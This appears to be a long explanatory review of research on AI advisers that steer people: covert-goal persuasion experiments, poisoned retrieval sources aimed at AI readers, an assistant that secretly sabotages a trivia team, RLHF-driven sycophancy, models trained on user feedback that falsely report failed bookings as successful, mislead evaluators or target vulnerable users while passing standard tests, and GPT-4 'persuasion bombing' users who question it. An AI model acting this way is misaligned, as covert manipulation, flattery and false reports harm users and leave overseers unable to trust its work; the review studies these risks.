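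Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the shift towards worse options, though with groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If the tactics do add little, somebody who wants to steer people needs no knowledge of psychology and can simply give the adviser the goal in a sentence or two. The tactics may even have a drawback, since the adviser that used them received the lowest ratings in both columns of the table.

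### Using more manipulation did not mean having more effect

Akbulut and colleagues tested the same comparison on a much larger scale, with 10,101 participants in nine studies. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the research expanded on the manipulation tests Google had published when it released the model.

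Participants first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or the share of a sum they would put into one of two funds. About a third then talked to a model that was instructed to pursue a covert goal using specific manipulative tactics, a condition the researchers call explicit steering. Another third were assigned to non-explicit steering, where the model had the covert goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. Conversations in both groups lasted at least five exchanges. The remaining third, the control group, turned over a set of information cards instead of talking to an AI.

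The cards were one-sided too. A participant whose cards favoured the risky fund saw three arguments for it and three against its rival. The study therefore measures how much a conversation adds to slanted text, and a result of "no difference" means only that the model did no better than the cards. The same conversations might have shown a larger effect if they had been compared with balanced information or no information.

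Afterwards, participants marked their position again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's goal, and as strengthened if it had been neutral or on the model's side and became more extreme. They then asked participants to act. In the policy studies, people could sign what they took to be a real petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars or pounds to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see a professional adviser about the portfolio they had just designed, and stake a smaller bonus on it. In health, they could ask to speak to a health adviser, or give up part of the bonus for a few days' supply of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

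| Domain | Beliefs | Petition or request for advice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models beat the cards on strengthened and flipped beliefs | Both models beat the cards | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both models beat the cards; explicit steering strengthened beliefs more | No significant difference | Both models beat the cards |
| Health | Explicit steering flipped more beliefs; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer than the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |

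The weak results in health may have several causes. Participants there found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable, perhaps because of its built-in caution on medical subjects. The control cards were also unusually effective in health. They were written as reviews from a focus group, and people may trust other patients more than analysts or search results. Because the model was persuasive in finance but hardly persuasive in health, a developer who had tested only one of these domains would have misjudged how persuasive it was in the other.

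Indian participants also responded differently from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, but they were not simply easier or harder to influence. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign, ask or pay even though their beliefs had strengthened less, so measuring opinion alone would have missed the difference in behaviour.

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency and maligning a group of people. How often a model uses these tactics is its propensity, which is separate from its efficacy, or how much it changes people's beliefs or actions. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the prompt had not called for any of them.

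In those same policy studies, one model gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other, but the two did not differ significantly on any outcome. Across all three domains, explicit instructions to manipulate gave a clear advantage on only two measures: strengthened beliefs in finance and flipped beliefs in health.

Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person siding with it, while those in which it maligned a group or raised doubts about the person's surroundings were more likely to. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the outcomes. A model may appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, in which case the resistance explains both the appeal and the failure. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they examined, so a few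 may be due to chance.

Propensity still matters for process harm, the wrong done by the attempt itself, and explicit steering was clearly worse by that measure. But propensity predicts outcomes poorly, so training a model to stop appealing to fear or guilt might not reduce its influence. Counting tactics can also miss a hidden goal, as the non-explicit condition shows. Rational persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, relies on transparent goals. The model in that condition was concealing its goal throughout, yet more than nine in ten of its responses contained none of the eight tactics, so a reader checking the responses one by one would pass nearly all of them.

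### Poisoned sources and false teammates

A hidden objective can also reach the person through the evidence the adviser uses. Many advisers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages to write from. Suppose someone with an interest in the training programme publishes a web page about similar schemes abroad, written to mislead any AI that reads it. The official's briefing may then be wrong even though it cites a real page and quotes it accurately.

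*The Illusion of Choice* tested such a system on decisions with a known right answer. The manipulated version drew on poisoned sources, and its system prompt told the model to reframe what it found. The largest drops in accuracy were 50 percentage points among people who used it and 28 among AI agents deciding on a person's behalf. Because the experiment combined poisoned sources with a hostile system prompt, it doesn't show how much an outsider could achieve without help from whoever runs the system.

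When new evidence arrived, the agents corrected their initial decision in 93% of cases, compared with 40% for people. But they also raised a false alarm about manipulation 48% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised that anything was wrong.

People's detection rates make suspicion a weak defence. If one adviser in twenty had been tampered with, and people caught 60% of those while wrongly suspecting 30% of the honest ones, they would raise 30 correct alarms and 285 false ones per thousand advisers. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be right, so an official who acted on every alarm would mostly be rejecting good advice. Real rates will differ from those in a synthetic test, but the problem arises whenever tampering is rare.

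An adviser that works with the same people repeatedly can also time its sabotage. In *Learning to Lie*, three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions together as part of a strategy game, and the people did not know that the assistant was working against them. The assistant used model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond and plans its actions from those predictions. It predicted how its teammates' trust would change and used this to steer the group's decisions. One version was based on findings from cognitive psychology and another on data about how people had behaved, and both harmed the team. The data-driven version was only slightly better at predicting people's judgements of their teammates, so an attacker could be effective using established findings from psychology.

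When the adviser is an adversary, the good record that leads people to defer to it may be part of the attack, because correct answers on minor questions can gain it influence over a major one. Checking a sample of its past advice would then make it look better than it is. However, a trivia game is very different from a government ministry, and a team that gets quick feedback on its answers gives an adversary unusually good data on how the team's trust rises and falls.

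### Whether people would resist if more were at stake

Sabour's participants chose products and decided how to handle quarrels in hypothetical scenarios. Participants in the DeepMind studies risked a few dollars at most. A natural objection is that people with more to lose would think harder, and that these experiments mostly measure politeness towards a chatbot.

Greubel and colleagues designed an experiment that answers much of this. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Each provider deducted a commission from every contribution and took a percentage of the final pot. The final value of the investment is

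(x − β) × (1 − α) × G

where x is the contribution, β the commission, α the percentage taken at the end and G the growth of the index over the whole plan. G is the same for both funds, so whichever has the larger value of (x − β) × (1 − α) pays more however the market moves. There is no trade-off between risk and return, and nobody can defend the worse fund as a matter of taste.

According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), one provider took 9% of the final pot, while the other took 3% but charged three times the commission. Suppose the commissions were £1 and £3 per contribution. Before growth, someone who contributes £20 each time keeps 19 × 0.91 = £17.29 of it with the first provider and 17 × 0.97 = £16.49 with the second. Someone who contributes £100 keeps £90.09 with the first and £94.09 with the second. The two are equal at about £33. This is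 easy to work out with a calculator, but someone who only glances at the fees sees that each provider charges less on one of them.

Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better fund. Others could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had secret instructions to promote a fund picked at random. Of these participants, 87% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 34% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The model was able to solve the problem, and identified the better fund in 99% of test runs when the researchers asked it neutrally.

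The chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Customers as a group therefore choose better with the chatbot than without it only if the product the seller promotes is the better one for more than about 55% of them. A bank that promotes whatever pays it most, regardless of the customer, could easily fall below that threshold.

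People did no better when they knew about the conflict of interest. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot was their own bank's assistant and that a person playing the bank would earn money depending on their choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35% chose correctly, about the same as before. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a study of more than 2,500 people in which warnings about a biased autocomplete tool also failed to stop users' opinions from moving towards the bias. In the fund experiment, a warning might fail because people who doubt the advice still can't tell which fund is better, and only the chatbot offers an argument. The Standard reports that Sabour's team called for more transparency about hidden motives. Fabian Herweg, one of the Bayreuth economists, says in a University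 of Bayreuth statement (2026) that transparency about the use of AI is not enough, and that the objectives built into the system are what matter.

Human salespeople on commission also steer their customers, and lay advisers in a further group did so too. They earned £2.50 for a successful recommendation, and when they promoted the worse fund, 49% of investors chose correctly. The bank's chatbot reduced correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more than they did. People who said they worked as financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's effect but did not match it. Most investors sent only one message, so persistence does not explain the chatbot's larger effect. The researchers' best explanation is that the chatbot argued more persuasively, with an average rating of 6.2 out of 9 compared with 4.7 for the humans. However, GPT-5 mini gave these ratings and had also written the chatbot's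 messages, so human readers still need to check this explanation.

Higher stakes probably make people rely somewhat less on bad AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using hard questions on which the researchers made sure the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, though nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and were more accurate. They also admitted ignorance more often, but still far less than people who had no AI. The wrong advice was not part of any scheme, so the experiments show how incentives affect reliance, but not how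 they affect people's resistance to an adviser that argues back.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. Participants made a real donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it shared more facts and gave more reasons, but donations did not differ between the groups. The study compared sources of advice rather than advisers with opposite goals, so advisers could have pushed donations in different directions and cancelled each other out. But the result also matches the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, in which people changed their opinions and signed petitions without donating significantly more. Most people have some idea of how much they want to give away,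 but they have no such starting point for choosing between two unfamiliar fee schedules, and there the chatbots did influence decisions about real money. The official's task of estimating what her programme achieved is more like choosing between fee schedules than deciding how much to donate.

The DeepMind policy studies also differ from real decision-making because participants could not leave the browser window. The researchers did not want them to discover that the campaign groups were fictitious. Participants therefore could not look anything up, ask a colleague or wait overnight before deciding. An official can do all of these, and an independent source could quickly expose a false claim. But she would have to think the briefing worth checking, and an adviser's hidden objective gives her no particular reason to think so.

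## How training produces influence that nobody asked for

An AI adviser can push people towards an answer even if nobody gave it a hidden objective. Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions, such as ratings, clicks or purchases. Those reactions depend on what people believe about an answer, so a chatbot can score higher by answering better or by changing what people believe. The official at the labour ministry could therefore get a flattering account of her training programme from a chatbot whose supplier only wanted satisfied customers.

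### How approval can favour flattery

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict how much people would like any new answer, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard form of the objective, which is to maximise

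average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

The distance is how far the chatbot's answers have drifted from those it gave before this training, and β sets how hard the training pushes for reward. The formula does not include accuracy, which counts only as far as the people comparing answers notice and prefer it.

Suppose the official writes that her programme clearly worked, because 70% of the trainees found jobs, and asks for a summary. A correct but unwelcome answer would point out that 68% of similar young people found jobs without it. A flattering answer would congratulate her and write the summary. If raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons, the most common kind of reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Training then changes the odds of flattery as follows:

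new odds = old odds × e^(0.405 × β) = old odds × 1.5^β

A chatbot that originally flattered her 30% of the time would do so 39% of the time with β at 1, 76% with β at 5 and 96% with β at 10. The raters prefer flattery 60 to 40 in all three cases, so a mild preference can produce a chatbot that flatters almost every time.

This is an example of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Raters do seem to prefer agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. To see how often reward models learn this preference, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed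 with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Truthful answers were therefore favoured more often than not, but a model was still more sycophantic overall after full RLHF than its predecessor. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like answers that seem supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

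### Training on the users' own ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each of several rounds, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that these users had rated especially well or badly.

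| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Report a success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act, such as starting to smoke | A good experience after going ahead | Leave out the risks |
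| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, although nobody had prompted the model to deceive or manipulate.

Most people seeking help would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because the tests did not reproduce the conversations in which the trained model misbehaved. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped reporting false successes and instead discouraged people from travelling, which is harder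 to detect.

None of these simulations involved real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in the setting about harmful acts was unrealistic. The simulations show what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Nobody asked the booking assistant to mislead anyone, so it is unclear whether its behaviour counts as manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four dimensions of manipulation. They do not claim that a system must meet a fixed threshold on each.

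A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. The influence follows a path from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the reward. The booking assistant's false report makes the user believe the trip is booked, so the user gives the assistant a thumbs-up. An incentive alone does not show that a system manipulates people, because training may never produce the behaviour that would exploit it.

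Carroll and colleagues define intent without requiring a mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One way they describe to test for this is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose the developer let users see the booking tool's error messages, so that false reports earned complaints, and trained the assistant again. If it then admitted failures, while a version whose users could not see the errors kept reporting successes, the false reports would look like a means of winning approval rather than random mistakes. The assistant can meet this definition without goals of its own, because its developer supplied the objective of approval.

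Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. The traveller can't see the failed booking, so the false report is covert. If the person knew about the influence and accepted it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

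One way to judge harm is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. The traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket clearly would have been. The question is much harder for someone whose political views have shifted, because nobody knows how those views would have changed without the system, and people disagree about which changes are bad. If we counted all deliberate influence as harmful, we would have to include software that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster.

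Intent is the most disputed of the four, and a definition based on likely effects, such as the one El-Sayed and colleagues use, need not include it. Intent still matters to a developer deciding what to fix. An accidental false report may need only a correction, but if the assistant makes false reports because they earn approval, the developer has to change what earns approval.

### Convincing evaluators and winning customers

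*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that paid evaluators were much more likely to accept a model's wrong output after training. Such evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. After training, evaluators approved more of the output although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 65.1% of wrong answers in one reading experiment, up from 41.0% before training, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%.

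These numbers are no longer good evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passages. The model could therefore learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly. When the researchers restored the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

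Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluation. In a further test on the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy improved little as its reward rose, but it did not fall, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. The researchers accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how far standard training leads models to act on it. The flawed set-up still resembles joint decisions in which nobody can look up the answer, such as the official's estimate of how her trainees would have fared without the programme.

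Models can also be trained on sales and votes instead of ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. The researchers trained the model on the version that the majority preferred, and in one variant also on the audience's stated reasons. They then used a larger model to check new messages for problems. The table gives the results for the variant that included the audience's reasons.

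| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
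| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In a sales pitch, one trained model described a watch case as having "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. Such problems became more common even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

In their abstract, El and Zou describe Qwen's change in the last row as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. The figure is correct, but it represents a rise from about one post in 60 to one in 21, and Llama's posts became more accurate. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but won only about 50.5% of contests against the untrained model's. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so an advantage gained with simulated customers can carry over to real ones. These participants were asked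 which description would make them more likely to buy, but were not tested on whether they noticed false claims.

### Sycophancy in a product people used

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the model had become too flattering. In one example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the chatbot replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet".

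OpenAI blamed the change on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small group of users who tried the update before its release generally liked it. A trial that measures whether users like a model cannot easily detect that it flatters them too much. The flattery became a public embarrassment because it was so extreme, and users might have mistaken a milder version for good service.

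Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured that milder kind in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They looked for "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models on average sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Another set described harmful acts such as deception and forging a signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

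These rates are for models from GPT-4o's generation, and newer models may flatter more or less. The forum's verdict is also a rough standard, since strangers who have heard only one side of a quarrel can misjudge it.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such answers affect readers. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic group rated themselves about 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to either judgement,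 nor did telling people that the reply came from a human.

Each experiment compared a flattering adviser with a critical one, so part of the difference may come from the critical adviser persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers also measured what people intended to do and did not check whether they apologised. The ratings of the chatbots are more directly relevant to training. In the two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings, or on how often people came back, would reward the sycophantic model, which made users less willing to apologise.

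### When checking made the AI argue harder

A sycophantic adviser gives way too easily, but an adviser can also fail to give way when it should. Walsh's MIT Sloan article *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group staff used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, many of which questioned the model's suggestions or asked for its reasons.

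When the consultants checked an answer, GPT-4 often defended it, even if it was wrong. It first added statistics and other material to support its original conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

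A sycophantic adviser moves towards the user's position, whereas GPT-4 in the consulting study tried to move users towards its own. Both behaviours can appear in the same reply. "You are correct in your assessment", for example, flatters a consultant even if the recommendation stays the same. One way to tell them apart is to check what changes the recommendation, which should depend on the evidence and not on the user's opinion alone. A sycophantic adviser changes its recommendation when only the user's opinion has changed, while GPT-4 in the study failed to change its recommendation when the evidence changed. If the official tested her adviser only by pretending to hold the opposite view, she could detect sycophancy but might mistake an adviser that ignores new evidence for a reliable one.

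The researchers attribute the behaviour to training that aims to keep users engaged. Training on human approval could plausibly reward it, since people may prefer a confident defence to an admission of error, but the study observed a finished model and cannot establish what in its training was responsible. Walsh also mentions no comparison group whose AI conceded its mistakes, so the study does not measure how much the arguing changed the consultants' recommendations. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and some of its successors may respond to challenges differently. Still, the consultants were doing what companies usually ask of a human reviewer, and they were asking the system that had produced the answer to help check it.

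## How persuasive AI is in experiments and in ordinary use

Many experiments have measured how much an AI's arguments change people's views, which the study of Boston Consulting Group staff did not. Most of these experiments were about political questions, and together they had more than 100,000 participants. Their results seem to conflict. In paid experiments, AI changes people's minds more than champion debaters do, but when people used a covertly persuasive chatbot for everyday tasks for eight weeks, their views hardly changed.

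### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate it again. Some ratings would have changed anyway, because people don't answer the same question identically twice. Researchers therefore assign some participants at random to a control group, which often chats with an AI about an unrelated subject. The effect is the difference between the groups, usually adjusted for where each person started:

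effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If the two averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. These are points on the rating scale, so the result does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot.

Studies that use different scales often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out people's answers are. If the standard deviation is 30 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 3 points.

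*Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* explains that the effect of an argument depends on who reads it and what they already think, so researchers have to test it on people. Using software to look for persuasive arguments in a model's answers costs much less, but it doesn't measure that effect.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, released the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The first three covered ten British policy questions. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking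 to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders had financial incentives to do well. In most groups, the best persuader could win £1,000, and the debaters also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results. The debaters chose the policy questions and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
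| Members of the public | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 |

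The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool the first three. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

During about eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

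Debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters needed fewer exchanges (4.7 on average, compared with 6.4 for the AI), so they may have been more persuasive per message. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write, not from better arguments.

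Some of the AI's advantage came from the experimental set-up. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled pasting, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. A human canvasser who could paste in prepared paragraphs might have done better. The experiments also did not test speech, or persuaders whom the participants already knew.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Talking to a chatbot had made no difference to giving in Cheung's donation experiment, but here Claude had explicit instructions to raise money by describing what each donation achieves. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written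 for Forethought, a research organisation, Linch (2026) considers the donation result overstated because a choice about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. That seems right, since people give away pennies from an unexpected bonus more easily than £20 a month from their own account.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Fading matters a great deal to a campaign that needs votes in six months, but less to an official who reads a briefing and makes a decision the same day.

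### Facts, accuracy, personalisation and model size

AISI's researchers took their instructions for the AI from an earlier, larger study of what makes chatbots persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The table shows how much persuasion changed when its researchers varied one feature at a time.

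| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o, similar in size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
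| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the final stage of training could matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group that wants a persuasive chatbot does not need a leading company's largest model.

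Personalisation mattered much less in the experiments than many people had feared. However, the models received only the user's opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine details such as age and political party. The experiments did not test personalisation based on far more information, such as an assistant would have after reading somebody's email for a year.

In the 2025 study, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions. AISI's 2026 experiments fit the same pattern, since slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Neither study shows why making more claims is more persuasive. More claims may raise the chance that one matters to a particular reader, or may simply make the case look strong. Long, rapid messages may also leave readers less time to think of objections.

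The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, 81% of them were broadly accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. For instance, when researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of these methods, because telling another model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

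*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy matters more when one side of the argument is false. In the study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI, which could substantially raise or lower average belief in it. When the AI was told to use only accurate information, its attempts to promote the theories lost most of their effect. The same instruction would probably restrain an adviser much less on a policy question, because there are usually plenty of true facts on both sides, while a false conspiracy theory has few in its favour.

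AI can also change voters' preferences between candidates, even though many voters already support a party. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. During election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video adverts do, again mainly through relevant facts and evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that AI outperformed standard campaign adverts in two experiments with 19,145 people, and that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested. But political adverts have small effects, so an AI can easily outperform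 them without changing the result of an election.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

All these experiments paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

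One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per session. A second group used an unmodified assistant. A third group also used an unmodified assistant, but finished with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

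Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a 0–100 scale, these shifts are about 1 point and 12 points, and the larger is close to AISI's result. If the policy had been on a ballot, the overt conversation would have shifted support by an estimated 21 percentage points. The estimate for covert persuasion is 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance.

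Covert persuasion was weaker partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest, along with prompts for conversations about money. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, and the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

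Too few opportunities can't explain the whole difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected opinions only through those conversations, the effect on a person who had one was about twice the group average:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not move further. The covert messages were probably too short to have more effect, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

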